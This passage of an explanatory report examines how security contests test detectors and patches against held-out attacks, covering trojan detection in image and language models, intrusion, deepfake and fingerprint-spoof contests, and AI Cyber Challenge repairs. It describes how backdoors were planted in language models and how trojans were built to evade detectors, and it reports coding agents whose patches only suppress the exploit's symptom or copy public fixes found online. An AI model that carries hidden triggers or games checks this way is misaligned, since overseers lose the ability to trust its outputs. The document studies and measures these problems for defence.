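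This comparison could not reveal over-specialisation. A February detector could score about equally on both hidden sets and still fail on models from December.

### New domains and language models

Moving to a new kind of model was harder still. Reese and colleagues report that techniques that worked for images often failed for language, and that teams had to do significant work each time the domain changed. Teams could usually reuse the general idea but not the detector.

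Some detectors did transfer between closely related rounds. SRI International, a research institute, built one for game-playing agents that had to cross a grid without stepping into lava. It measured how strongly each part of the scene pushed the agent towards or away from an action. Lava pushed clean agents towards turning back but did not have this effect on trojaned ones. The detector had an AUC of 0.99 in its first round and, without any adjustment, 0.98 in the next, which randomised the grid. It may have transferred because it looked for changes in how the agent responded to the scene, whatever the trigger was. The two games were very similar, however.

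The language-model results are the hardest to interpret. In the April 2024 round, Purdue and SRI both scored a perfect AUC of 1.00. Yet the executive summary of the same report calls language models a "security crisis" and says they make traditional detection methods obsolete.

The trojans used in that round reconcile the two. The test team had trained each trojaned model to give a fixed response to a fixed phrase. The models memorised these texts so thoroughly that they tended to complete them after seeing only the beginning. For example, a model trained on the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would always continue "mercury" with the other two words. SRI's detector looked for sequences that a model had memorised unusually well. Purdue's detector, BAIT, tried each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary as a possible first word of the planted response and checked whether the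 model continued with unusual certainty. Both methods were good at finding memorised text, but an attacker doesn't need to use memorised text.

The round also had only 12 test models. If six of them had trojans, a detector that misses a third of such trojans would still have a 9% chance of catching all six. BAIT's developers tested it more widely, on 125 models including three closed commercial ones, and report an average AUC of 0.98. But they planted fixed responses in those models as well.

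TrojAI's test team recognised the problem and made subtler trojans. In one type, the model answered the user's question correctly and then went on to advertise an invented product related to the question. The advertisement's wording changed with the question, and the model produced advertisements that were not in its training data, so there was no single planted response to recover. The trigger was still a fixed phrase, but other researchers in the programme planted trojans that respond to a topic, such as computer science, however the user words the request.

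Scores for removing trojans have a similar limitation. TrojAI ranked these entries by fidelity:

(share of the attack's success removed) × (share of normal performance kept)

An entry that cuts a trojan's success rate from 100% to 20% and keeps 90% of the model's accuracy scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. In a late-2024 snapshot of one language-model leaderboard, the best entry scored 0.52 and the organisers' example code scored 0.45. The first factor covers only the trigger the organisers planted, and Reese and colleagues warn that defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is clean. They recommend combining detectors with checks on where models and data come from, input filters, and monitoring of the model in use.

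### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

TrojAI's organisers designed each round's trojans themselves. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference whose organisers also asked entrants to make trojans, then used one entrant's method to test detectors.

In the main detection track, entrants received image classifiers labelled as clean or trojaned and had to say which of a further set had trojans. The organisers had made the trojans hard to find by starting from a clean network and training it to stay similar to clean networks while it learned the trigger. To be fair to entrants with less computing power, the rules barred all entrants from training more trojaned networks, so their detectors could learn only from trojans the organisers had made.

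In the evasion track, entrants trained 200 trojaned networks to recognise handwritten digits. Each trojan had to work on more than 97% of images with its trigger. The organisers ran three existing detectors on the networks and scored each entry by the highest AUC any detector achieved, with the lowest score winning. They then used an evasion method from a team called NJUST to make 1,000 networks for a final round, half of them with trojans. Mazeika and colleagues call this the winning method, but in their results NJUST came second, with a score of 52.6% against the leader's 49.3%.

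The results below are AUC in percent. Neural Cleanse and ABS are versions of trigger inversion, and MNTD is a classifier that learns which test inputs reveal differences between trojaned and clean networks.

| Detector | Detection track | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| Best entry | 99.98 | 100.00 |
| Neural Cleanse | 73.7 | 60.3 |
| MNTD | 63.4 | 49.8 |
| ABS | 62.9 | 49.0 |

The columns are not directly comparable, because the detection track used four image datasets and the final round used only handwritten digits. Still, Mazeika and colleagues found that all three existing detectors did significantly worse on the new trojans than on the organisers' own, and two did no better than guessing. Contest entrants detected the same trojans almost perfectly, with two teams scoring 100% and Exness, which won the detection track, scoring 99.7%.

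The organisers conclude that a trojan which evades existing detectors may still be easy for a new one to detect. NJUST had over-specialised its attacks by fitting its trojans to the detectors in the scoring system, which left them with little protection against other detectors. But the entrants knew what they were trying to detect in the final round and could develop detectors for it, so their scores are weak evidence of how a detector finished beforehand would have done. The failure of the existing detectors is better evidence of that.

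The evasion track's scoring was also flawed. Two of the three detectors used fixed rules, and entrants could improve their scores by pushing the AUC of these detectors below 50%. Such scores overstated the evasion, because a defender can turn an AUC of 40% into 60% by reversing the detector's answers. After allowing for this, Mazeika and colleagues still found the winning trojans harder to detect than their own.

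The near-perfect detection scores should also be treated with caution. Exness analysed the weights using simple summary figures for each layer, and one of the teams that scored 100% in the final round applied a classifier directly to the weights. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that it may be difficult to insert a trojan without leaving a large mark on a network's weights, which would help defenders. Alternatively, the detectors may have learned to recognise how the contest produced its trojaned networks. The organisers made each one by further training a clean network, and a classifier could have detected that extra training whether or not it involved a trojan. To rule this out, the organisers would have needed clean networks that had gone through the same extra training.

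Entrants were much less successful at locating triggers. In a separate track, they had to mark the area of the image that the trigger covered, and the best entry's overlap with the true area was only 28.4%. A detector can apparently recognise a trojaned network without finding much of the trigger. Most winning entries used different methods for different datasets and network designs, and Mazeika and colleagues leave open whether a single method could do as well on all of them.

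## Held-out attacks in intrusion, deepfake and biometric contests

TrojAI's test team ran detectors on models from other rounds to learn how the detectors handled unfamiliar trojans. Organisers can also build this test into a contest by scoring every entry on kinds of attack its developers have not seen. Contests on network intrusions, faked video, faked speech and fake fingerprints have all tried this, the earliest in 1998.

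### Building a held-out set

Organisers who hold out whole families of attack first need to decide what counts as a family. Two faked voices made with different settings of one program may share the same flaws, in which case a detector trained on one has in effect been trained on the other. The latest edition of ASVspoof, a contest series on faked speech, had eight training attacks. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) describes them as eight distinct text-to-speech methods, but *Improving Out-of-Domain Audio Deepfake Detection via Layer Selection and Fusion* (2025) points out that only four text-to-speech systems produced all eight. Organisers who group attacks by the program or material used to make them, or by the weakness they exploit, will have fewer families but can be surer that the held-out ones are new.

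A detector can also do well by remembering faces if the same people appear in the training and test videos. If the organisers make attacks on one machine and harmless examples on another, it can learn to tell the machines apart. The test set therefore needs new people, settings and equipment, spread evenly across the attacks and harmless examples.

If a test changes all of these at once, organisers cannot tell why a detector fails. To find out, they can test four combinations: known and new attacks, each on familiar and new source material. Suppose a detector catches 95% of known attacks on familiar material and 90% on new material, but only 60% of new attacks on familiar material and 55% on new material. The new attacks lower its detection rate by 35 percentage points, and the new material lowers it by only five.

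Organisers also have to keep the set secret, and some do this more strictly than others. TrojAI's entrants never received the test models. In the intrusion contests described below, entrants received the test data without labels, ran their own detectors on it and sent back a list of alarms. This was easier to organise, but organisers had to trust entrants not to study the data by hand.

Finally, organisers should publish separate results for known and unknown attacks, because a combined score can hide a weakness like Defence A's in the earlier example. The test set should also include fresh examples of known attacks. Without them, readers cannot tell whether a low score comes from the unknown attacks or from a test that was hard in other ways.

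### DARPA's intrusion detectors

An intrusion detector monitors a network's traffic or a computer's activity logs and raises an alarm at signs of an attack. In 1998, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested detectors funded by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, which also sponsored the test. Real traffic would have exposed private messages, so the laboratory simulated an Air Force base's traffic, using programs that imitated hundreds of people sending mail, browsing the web and writing software. Six research groups received seven weeks of training data with the attacks labelled, then two weeks of unlabelled test data containing 120 attacks.

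*Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems* (Lippmann, Fried and colleagues) divides the attacks into four categories. Probes scan a network for weaknesses, and denial-of-service attacks disrupt a machine or service. In remote-to-local attacks, an outsider gains access to a machine, and in user-to-root attacks, an ordinary user takes full control of one. In each category, the test set contained some attacks that had not appeared in training.

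The two best detectors in each attack category, set to allow ten false alarms a day, caught between 63% and 93% of the old attacks, depending on the category. They caught fewer than 25% of the new denial-of-service and remote-to-local attacks, but their results for old and new attacks did not differ significantly on probes and user-to-root attacks.

Lippmann and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the new attacks resembled the old ones. The new user-to-root attacks exploited different weaknesses, but many ended with the attacker opening a command prompt with full privileges, which detectors could recognise from training. A contest that held out only probes and user-to-root attacks would have revealed no sign of over-specialisation.

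It was hard to tell from the overall scores that the detectors did badly on new attacks. The best detector caught about 75% of all the test attacks with fewer than two false alarms a day, because its hand-written rules found almost all the old ones. But the top three detectors each missed all four attacks that the laboratory had invented for the evaluation. Small changes to an old attack could also be enough to evade detection. Most detectors missed a variant that differed from the training version only in the size of the files the attacker downloaded.

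The laboratory's 1999 evaluation focused mainly on new attacks. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, describes a test with eight research groups and more than 200 attacks of 58 types. Only one of the three training weeks contained attacks. These were mainly meant to show entrants how to report a detection, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset*. The best detectors in each category caught 72% of old, undisguised attacks and 19% of new ones, again at ten false alarms a day. No detector caught any instance of ten of the 58 types.

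The drop had other causes besides over-specialisation. The laboratory had added a Windows NT computer to the targets, and many attacks on it succeeded unnoticed because the developers had little experience with its logs. Some detectors did not monitor the network service that an attack used, so they would have missed it however well they generalised. The 19% figure also comes from only 45 new attacks. The scoring was generous, however, because it ignored attacks that a detector was not designed to catch. A drop of 53 points between two groups of attacks on the same simulated base is still strong evidence that rules written for known attacks did not carry over to new ones.

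Anomaly detection, one approach in the 1998 evaluation, avoided this weakness. An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like and raises an alarm at anything unusual, so it has no list of known attacks to overfit. The one entered in 1998 caught all 22 user-to-root attacks on a Solaris computer, with slightly more than ten false alarms a day. But its results depended on how realistic the simulated normal activity was, and doubts about that realism became the main objection to the DARPA evaluations.

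### Traces of the simulation

McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, found no published evidence that anyone had checked whether the simulated traffic would set off as many false alarms as real traffic. He estimated that the simulated base, with hundreds of workstations, produced a few tens of kilobits of traffic a second, whereas a university building with about 100 workstations averaged around 500 kilobits a second. Real networks also carry a lot of malformed and odd-looking data, which the simulation seemed to lack.

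McHugh also criticised the attack distribution. The 1998 data contained 114 user-to-root attacks and 64 probes, although probes were by far the most common attack in practice. Most of the attacks in the test phase targeted a few machines, and 45 targeted the same one. Entrants could have learned this from the training data and set their detectors to watch only those machines, which would have reduced false alarms without making the detectors better. He did not accuse anyone of doing so.

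Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, built a detector that should not have worked. It read a single byte of each incoming request to open a connection and raised an alarm if that byte had a value absent from the attack-free training data. They tried many versions, each reading a different byte, used the labelled attacks from the training weeks to pick the promising ones, and ran these on the test weeks. They then ran them again with real traffic from a university server mixed in, which kept all 177 attacks but made the background traffic more realistic.

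| Byte examined | Simulated traffic: attacks caught (false alarms) | Mixed traffic: attacks caught (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's address, third byte | 79 (43) | 0 (0) |
| Sender's address, fourth byte | 71 (16) | 0 (0) |
| Time to live, a counter that expires lost packets | 24 (4) | 5 (43) |
| Window size, high byte | 15 (2) | 7 (112) |

The best version caught 45% of the attacks on simulated traffic. The top four systems in the official evaluation had caught between 40% and 55%.

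The sender's address was so revealing because the attack-free weeks contained only 29 different outside addresses, half of which appeared in the first 0.1% of the traffic. An attacker's address was therefore almost bound to be new. The university server received connections from 24,924 addresses, and new ones kept arriving. The simulation also affected the time-to-live counter, which was one lower in many attack packets than in ordinary traffic. Mahoney and Chan attribute this to the laboratory generating the two kinds of traffic on different machines. Their real traffic came from one university department a few years later, so some differences were to be expected, but that hardly explains how a detector could go from detecting 79 attacks to detecting none.

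Holding out attacks does not protect against traces like these. The laboratory made old and new attacks with the same equipment, so a detector could catch a new attack by recognising the equipment. The traces do not explain the low scores on new attacks, because they would have helped detectors with those too. If some entries did rely on the traces, 19% was an overestimate.

Lippmann, Haines and researchers at NIST later conceded in *An Overview of Issues in Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (Mell, Hu and colleagues) that the field had no comprehensive and scientifically rigorous way to test these systems. KDnuggets (2007) reports that researchers kept using the DARPA data, and a dataset derived from it for a machine-learning contest, for lack of anything better. By then the new attacks of 1998 and 1999 had been public for years, so anyone could design a detector around them.

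### Faked video

Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, which ended in 2020, kept its test videos secret and had entrants submit their models. In this contest, a deepfake was a video in which a neural network had replaced one person's face with another's. Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) describe in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* how they made more than 100,000 fake clips from footage of paid actors. They used several face-swapping methods but made most of the clips with one, because most public deepfakes came from similar software. They assigned each actor to only one of four sets: training, validation, a public test of 4,000 videos and a private test of 10,000.

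Splitting by actor stopped detectors from scoring well by memorising faces, but it did not hold out forgery methods. The private test also included deepfakes from outside the contest. The Jerusalem Post's *Identifying 'deepfakes' remains major challenge in cyberspace* reports that half of the test's clips came from the internet, and these could contain forgeries made with methods Facebook had not used.

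Meta reports that the best accuracy was 82.56% on the public test and 65.18% on the private test. Different models achieved these two scores, so the 17-point gap does not show how much any one model's accuracy fell. The rankings also changed considerably. The winner on the private test had placed fourth on the public one, and the next four had placed 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th.

The size of the drop is uncertain because the contest's website, Deepfake Detection Challenge, describes the 65.18% as average precision, a different measure from accuracy. The contest also ranked entries by log loss, which is the cross-entropy that TrojAI used at first. Some entries may therefore have changed places because their probabilities were too extreme on unfamiliar videos, not because they missed more fakes.

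Fortune (2020) reports that Facebook's researchers were encouraged because models that did well on the public test also tended to do best on the private one. They thought this showed that the same techniques would work on deepfakes made by new methods. But the company also said that detecting unseen methods was still an open research problem. These views are compatible, because the better of the more than 2,000 entries will usually stay ahead of the worse ones even if all of them lose accuracy. The public ranking could therefore help a buyer choose the best available detector, but the public accuracy was a poor guide to how many fakes that detector would miss.

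*Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes a more recent contest that combined several of these safeguards. The organisers released the test set only 24 hours before the deadline and allowed one submission. They could not rule out that someone had labelled the test images by hand, so they collected the leading teams' code and models and ran them on a second, private test set, which took precedence in the final ranking. The order of the teams barely changed, and the organisers concluded that nobody had tuned an entry to the first test set.

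That conclusion seems reasonable, but it concerns over-fitting. If all the leading detectors lost 20 points on a new method of forgery, their order might not change. Entrants could also train on any public dataset. The organisers could keep their images secret but could not ensure that the methods used to make them were new to every entrant.

### Faked speech

Banks and other organisations sometimes verify a customer's identity by voice. The ASVspoof contests test detectors meant to protect voice verification from synthetic speech and from recordings converted to sound like someone else. ASVspoof has held out attacks more systematically than the deepfake contests.

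In the 2019 edition, the training and development sets contained fakes from six algorithms, and the final evaluation set contained fakes from 13. *Spooftral* (2026) counts 11 of the 13 as unseen. The other two were algorithms from the training set, but the organisers had trained them on different recordings. *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) counts all 13 as unseen. A detector's score on "unseen attacks" from that edition therefore depends partly on whether a retrained version of a familiar algorithm counts as new.

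The 2019 recordings had a flaw similar to the one in the DARPA data. Müller and colleagues reported in 2021 that genuine clips tended to have longer silences at the beginning and end than faked ones. Models given only the length of the opening silence did much better than guessing. The pattern appeared in both the training and evaluation sets, so it could help a detector identify attacks that were not in the training set. In 2022, Müller and colleagues found that detectors performed far worse on recordings of politicians and celebrities collected from the internet than on ASVspoof's own data.

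The organisers made the next test, ASVspoof 5, harder in several ways. For this edition, whose first results appeared in 2024, they replaced studio recordings with crowdsourced ones made in many different conditions. According to *A Training-Efficient Transformer-Based Anti-Spoofing Network for Logical Access in ASVspoof 5* (2026), the training and development sets contain eight attacks each and the evaluation set contains 16, with no speakers or attacks shared between any of the sets.

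Entrants can therefore train a detector on the first eight attacks, test it on the next eight in the development set, and change their approach if it fails, all before the final test on 16 more. Such checks are needed because existing detectors tend to overfit their training data, according to *XMUspeech Systems for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2025), an account by one of the entrants. The final test is harder than the development test, as only the evaluation set includes adversarial attacks, which alter a fake further to mislead automatic systems. The evaluation set also includes speech that has gone through many kinds of audio compression, which may partly explain why a detector does worse there than on the development set. None of the 16 attacks appears in training, so the evaluation set has no known attacks for comparison.

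ASVspoof 5 also addresses a problem that the NTIRE organisers left open, which is that entrants' training data may include the evaluation attacks. In its closed condition, entrants may train only on the official training data, which ensures that the evaluation attacks are new to their detectors and makes the scores better evidence of generalisation. In the open condition, entrants may use other data, so the scores are closer to what a company could achieve by training on everything it can find.

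The main measure is the equal error rate. A detector scores each clip, and this is its error rate at the threshold where it rejects genuine speech as often as it accepts fakes. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper about a commercial detector, collects results for several competitors. The company Reality Defender had an equal error rate of 5.5% in the challenge itself. By November 2026, the public leaderboard Speech DF Arena listed four other commercial detectors with rates between 0.38% and 0.79% on ASVspoof 5 evaluation data.

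These scores can no longer show a tenfold improvement against unseen attacks, because the organisers have released the evaluation recordings. A developer can now train on them or adjust a detector until it does well on them. The leaderboard also does not document which part of the evaluation data it uses. The detectors may well be much better than those of 2024, but the scores can't establish how much better they are against unfamiliar attacks.

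Researchers can get better evidence by keeping the training data fixed and changing the test. *Improving Out-of-Domain Audio Deepfake Detection via Layer Selection and Fusion* trains its detectors only on the ASVspoof 5 training set, then tests them on the contest's other two sets and several outside collections. One of these collections has fakes in languages absent from training, and in another the exact types of attack are unknown, as they would be in ordinary use. The researchers still made choices about what to include, removing one older synthesis method on the grounds that it did not produce real deepfakes.

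### Fake fingerprints

LivDet, which began in 2009, tests whether software can distinguish a live finger from an artificial one. The families are easier to define here, because each material leaves its own marks on the image. *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) competition series* (2022) explains that the first three editions used essentially the same materials, which may have led entrants to tune their software to the look of particular ones. In 2015, the organisers added materials to the test set that were not in the training set. Since 2017, the two sets have used different materials. The organisers reasoned that a defender cannot know in advance which material an attacker will choose.

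Some of the hidden materials were similar to known ones. The 2015 contest also tested complete fingerprint readers, with about 200 attempts for each of five materials. *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) competition series* (2016) lists three recipes that entrants knew and two that they did not, a silicone rubber and a new form of gelatin. Both silicone and gelatin had featured in the 2011 test, so detecting these fakes did not necessarily mean that a reader could detect very different ones.

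The 2021 edition also held out a technique for making fakes. According to *LivDet 2021 Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition* (2021), all the training fakes came from people who had cooperated in having their fingers copied. The test set added fakes made by a second technique, ScreenSpoof. The test set also used fingerprints from 41 people who were not among the 25 in the training set. The organisers designed separate experiments for new materials and new techniques, which makes a failure easier to explain than if the test reported only one overall score.

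But the organisers had used some of the "unknown" materials before. For one of the two scanners, the materials were Body Double, Elmer's glue and a mixture called Mix 1. The organisers had introduced Mix 1 in the previous edition and had used Body Double to test readers ten years earlier. They recommended that entrants train only on the official data but accepted software trained on other data as well. A team with examples of these materials could therefore have trained on them without breaking any rule, and its score would then have measured performance on known attacks.

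### How far the organisers' choice decides the result

The organisers of every contest in this section chose the unknown attacks themselves. They could include only attacks they knew of and could make, which were usually related to those in the training set.

The number of attack families is also small, even when the number of examples is huge. ASVspoof 5's evaluation set has 680,774 clips but only 16 attacks. Neural Defend's paper reports that its detector catches at least 99.9% of the fakes from 15 of them. Even if a detector handled all 16, and the organisers had drawn them at random from all the attacks in use, it could still fail on up to 17% of attack families, at 95% confidence, by the calculation used earlier for reworded attacks. The organisers did not draw the attacks at random, so even this limit is optimistic.

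For these reasons a bad result on held-out attacks is more informative than a good one. When detectors caught 72% of old attacks and 19% of new ones, the gap showed that the first figure did not apply to attacks in general, whether or not the new ones were typical. A detector that does equally well on both may have learned something general about attacks. But the new attacks may simply have resembled the old ones, as with the probes of 1998, or the detector may have learned to recognise the organisers' equipment.

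A good result on held-out attacks is still useful. The organisers choose the attacks without reference to any entry, and every entrant faces the same ones, so the comparison is fair. The result can also be a reasonable guide to how a detector will perform against attackers who use popular software and do not adjust it to the detector. Many people who make deepfakes probably work this way. For them, it mainly matters whether the organisers' attacks resemble those in circulation. Organisers can improve the match by freezing the entries and then collecting fakes made afterwards. They would have to keep collecting new fakes, because each collection stops being unseen once they publish it.

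Held-out tests have also influenced what researchers work on. After the 1998 results, Lippmann and colleagues urged the field to focus on detecting new attacks instead of extending lists of rules for old ones. An overall score of 75% would probably not have had that effect.

A held-out attack is less informative about attackers who study the defence. Lincoln Laboratory partly covered this case in its 1999 evaluation by rewriting some old attacks to evade the kind of network detector it had tested the year before. Network detectors did much worse on the rewritten probes and user-to-root attacks. Detectors that read the Solaris computer's own logs still caught the user-to-root attacks accurately, because the laboratory had designed the disguise for network traffic, and the logs recorded what the attacker did on the machine.

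## Software patches that stop the test exploit but leave the flaw

While an intrusion or deepfake detector faces many attacks in a contest, a software patch may face only one, and the patch's developer usually has a copy of it. Organisers check that the patched program still compiles, try the proof of vulnerability on it, and run its ordinary tests, called functional tests.

A patch can pass all three checks and leave the flaw in place. Suppose a program reads photo files that contain a title and the photographer's name. For each of these, the file states a length, and a shared function, `copy_text`, copies that many characters into a space with room for 64. The function never checks the length, so longer text overwrites whatever is next to it in memory. The organisers' proof of vulnerability is a file with a 200-character title, and a repair system returns this patch, in which the plus sign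 marks the new line:

```
read_title(file):
+   if file.title_length > 64: return error
    copy_text(file.title, file.title_length)

read_photographer(file):
    copy_text(file.photographer, file.photographer_length)
```

The program builds, rejects the test file without crashing, and passes its functional tests, which use ordinary photos. But a file with a 200-character photographer's name still crashes it. The repair system should have put the length check inside `copy_text`, where it would have protected both fields.

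Suppose another system does put the check there but sets the limit at 20 characters. This removes the flaw, but it also rejects a harmless 30-character title, which nobody will notice if the test photos all have short titles.

*Repairing vulnerabilities without invisible hands* (2025) calls a patch plausible if it passes all the available tests, and correct if it has the same effect as the developers' fix. The first photo patch is overfitted, because it passes the tests without fixing the cause. The second falls into a separate group, because it removes the vulnerability but breaks something the tests don't cover.

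The problem is older than patches written by language models. In 2015, Qi and colleagues re-examined patches from GenProg and similar repair programs and found that most were wrong and many simply deleted functionality. That year, Smith and colleagues gave repair programs one set of tests and withheld another. Many patches that passed the first set failed tests in the second. A repair program tries candidates until one passes, so it selects for anything that satisfies the tests, whether or not it fixes the bug. A Kaggle entrant who keeps every change that raises the public score can overfit in the same way.

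### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the US government's agency for advanced health research. Entrants built systems that had to find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. The challenge's predecessor, the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, used simplified programs written for the contest.

In the semifinal, the systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15 of them (DARPA, 2024). Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final, where the systems ran for about 143 hours on 53 challenge projects, according to *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026). The organisers scored 48 of these projects, which were based on 24 C and Java programs such as Wireshark, a network traffic analyser, and contained 63 vulnerabilities. Organisers wrote most of the vulnerabilities by hand, modelling them on past flaws,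 so that language models could not have learned the fixes in training. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 70 known vulnerabilities, of which the finalists found 54 and patched 43. The higher total may include flaws in the five unscored projects.

A correct patch earned three to six points, depending on how quickly the team submitted it, while a proof of vulnerability earned one or two. The organisers gave patches more weight because they save developers more work. Teams could also earn points by assessing warnings from other software and by matching patches to the right exploits. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) adds that a patch could not alter the functional tests and that the organisers assessed patches by hand after the contest. The official results therefore did not depend only on automatic checks.

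Wrong submissions reduced a team's score for the project concerned. A team lost almost nothing if 90% of its submissions were right, 6% of that score if half were right, and 13% if 40% were right. The organisers kept the penalty small to leave room for experiment. A software maintainer would probably be much less tolerant of a system whose patches were wrong half the time.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) announced that Team Atlanta had won. The team scored 392.8 points, and Trail of Bits came second with 219.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to reliability, because several systems stopped working partway through. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to the quality of each team's patches. However, accuracy decided second place. Theori lost enough points for wrong submissions to finish 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, which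 it would otherwise have beaten.

### Pooling every team's exploits

In the semifinal, a team could score for a patch only if it had its own proof of vulnerability for the same flaw. This disadvantaged systems that were good at patching but poor at finding flaws. For the final, the organisers tested each patch against every team's proofs of vulnerability.

Zhang and colleagues give fairness as the reason for the change, but it also made the test harder to pass with a narrow patch. If a rival had found the crash caused by a long photographer's name, the first photo patch would have failed. Each system worked without access to its rivals' exploits, so those exploits served as held-out attacks on its patch. The exploits also came from independent developers, so the organisers did not have to think of every variant themselves.

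The strength of this test varies from flaw to flaw. If only one team found a flaw, the pool contains only that team's exploits. A large pool may also lack variety. One finalist, Lacrosse, submitted more than 1,200 proofs of vulnerability for a single flaw, which may have tested a patch no more thoroughly than a few varied ones. The systems also made all the exploits in the pool for the unpatched program, so none was an attempt to get around a particular patch.

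Organisers also have to decide which exploits belong to the same flaw. In shadowsocks-libev, a program for routing internet traffic, the code for reading the words "true", "false" and "null" contained the same mistake three times. Team Atlanta's system had an exploit only for "true", but its patch corrected all three. The organisers had counted them as separate vulnerabilities, so a patch for "true" alone would have been correct by their count, although a maintainer could reasonably call it incomplete.

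### What expert reviewers found

To see how well simpler tools would have done, Zhang and colleagues ran two reference agents on the 63 vulnerabilities. One was a 2025 version of Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. The other was MultiRetrieval, a basic patching agent from Team Atlanta's system. Each agent received a working exploit and a crash report, and ran three times on every flaw, with up to three patches per run. Two experts then reviewed the patches that passed all the automatic checks.

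The experts judged 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%) to be semantically wrong, meaning they did not properly fix the flaw or damaged the program in some other way. A contest that relied on automatic checks alone would have ranked MultiRetrieval first, by 57 patches to 53, but the review put Claude Code ahead by 33 to 31. Neither margin is large enough to establish which agent is better.

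Among the more accurate finalists, Team Atlanta got six of its 37 counted patches wrong (16%) and Trail of Bits got five of its 24 wrong (21%). These rates are not directly comparable with those of the reference agents, because the finalists could hold back patches they doubted, and their wrong patches may include some that failed an automatic check that every reference patch had passed. Across all seven finalists, 103 of 202 counted patches were wrong, but Theori and another team, Fuzzing Brain, produced 89 of the wrong ones, largely in bursts on one or two projects.

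Some errors in the reference agents' patches came from fitting the patch to the exploit. When a flaw made a program loop forever, agents often capped the number of repetitions, which suppresses the symptom without correcting the cause of the loop. Other fixes were incomplete, such as one for the PDF software PDFBox that made an XML reader safer but left out a critical security setting.

Other patches changed what the program normally does. One for libavif, an image library, produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Another, for software that unpacks archives, rewrote links between files when it should only have checked that they were safe. Such patches may stop every exploit, so pooling more exploits would not expose their errors. Organisers need better functional tests to catch them.

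Zhang and colleagues do not count the errors of each kind, but Team Atlanta's later *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) does, using the same 63 vulnerabilities. The team ran ten combinations of coding agents and language models once on each vulnerability. They reviewed all 630 results by hand and found 145 patches that had passed every automatic check but were wrong. The last column below is an interpretation of the team's descriptions, and some patches fall into more than one row.

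| What was wrong | Number | Fits the exploit? |
|---|---|---|
| Changed or broke normal function | 55 | No |
| Suppressed the symptom | 38 | Yes |
| Added a check that was too weak or incomplete | 28 | Yes |
| Used an unsuitable function or data type | 15 | Sometimes |
| Chose the wrong kind of protection | 15 | Sometimes |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 | Unclear |

Suppressed symptoms and weak checks together account for 66 of the 155 entries, so fitting the exploit is common but is not the only serious fault. In one of the "sometimes" cases, agents patching Wireshark still trusted a length that the attacker controls. In another, they restricted a dangerous lookup feature in the logging software Log4j to certain protocols when they should have disabled it.

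The 2026 agents did better than the 2025 version of Claude Code. The best correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws, compared with 33 for the 2025 version, but about 20% of its patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong, as were about 40% of the weakest agent's. After a failed attempt, each agent saw the error output and could try again, with three attempts in all. This probably helped agents correct real mistakes, but it also let them adjust a patch until the known exploit stopped working.

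Competitors carried out much of this research. Many of the researchers on the paper by Zhang and colleagues belonged to Team Atlanta, and others to Fuzzing Brain or Lacrosse. Some worked for Kudu Dynamics, which organised the contest. Team Atlanta also supported the research with a gift. The researchers had an interest in showing that the finalists had improved on ordinary coding agents, and deciding whether a patch is semantically correct involves judgement. However, the reference agent with the highest error rate they report is Team Atlanta's own MultiRetrieval. When they wrote, DARPA had not yet released the contest data, so outsiders could not repeat the review.

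### Planted flaws and unplanned ones

Team Atlanta's patches did much worse on flaws that the organisers had not planted, which were either already in the original software or introduced by accident when the others were planted. *PatchIsland* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the team's patching system, reviews the 42 patches the team submitted in the final, of which the organisers accepted 31. (Zhang and colleagues count 37 because they leave out duplicates.) Only one of the 28 patches for planted flaws was wrong, compared with 10 of the 14 for unplanted ones.

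In one failure, an input crashed a program as it parsed data in a common text format. The patch caught the error at the top level and returned an empty result, but left the faulty parsing code unchanged.

Kim and colleagues think the difference arose because the unplanned flaws had no functional tests written for them. That is plausible, since a patch that disables a feature can still pass if no test uses that feature. The team had seen the same problem during development, when some of their agents quickly produced patches that removed a function or made it stop early. Their system accepted the first patch that passed, so they ran more reliable agents first. But the unplanned flaws may have been harder to fix, and 14 patches are too few to separate the two explanations.

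If missing tests are the main cause, a contest whose planted flaws have careful tests will overstate how well repair systems work on newly discovered flaws. If a contest uses only historical flaws, agents can find the fixes online. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes agents with internet access that searched for a bug's public report and copied the official fix.

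### Extra checks and what they cost

Finalists could test a patch on several exploits for the same flaw before submitting it. Zhang and colleagues note that the more accurate systems tended to use several exploits, fuzzing after the patch, or a language model that criticised the patch. They did not test these measures separately, and the contest results cannot isolate their effects. Theori's system tested patches on all the exploits it had, yet only 32% of its counted patches were correct.

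Fuzzing runs a program on automatically varied inputs and checks for crashes. After a repair, it can search for variants of the original exploit that still work. The system built by Shellphish, another finalist, fuzzed patched programs for five minutes, and all 11 of its counted patches were correct. But by the calculation used earlier for clean records, 11 successes are compatible with an error rate of up to 24%, at 95% confidence. Zhang and colleagues think that strict filtering and the particular flaws Shellphish patched probably contributed to its record.

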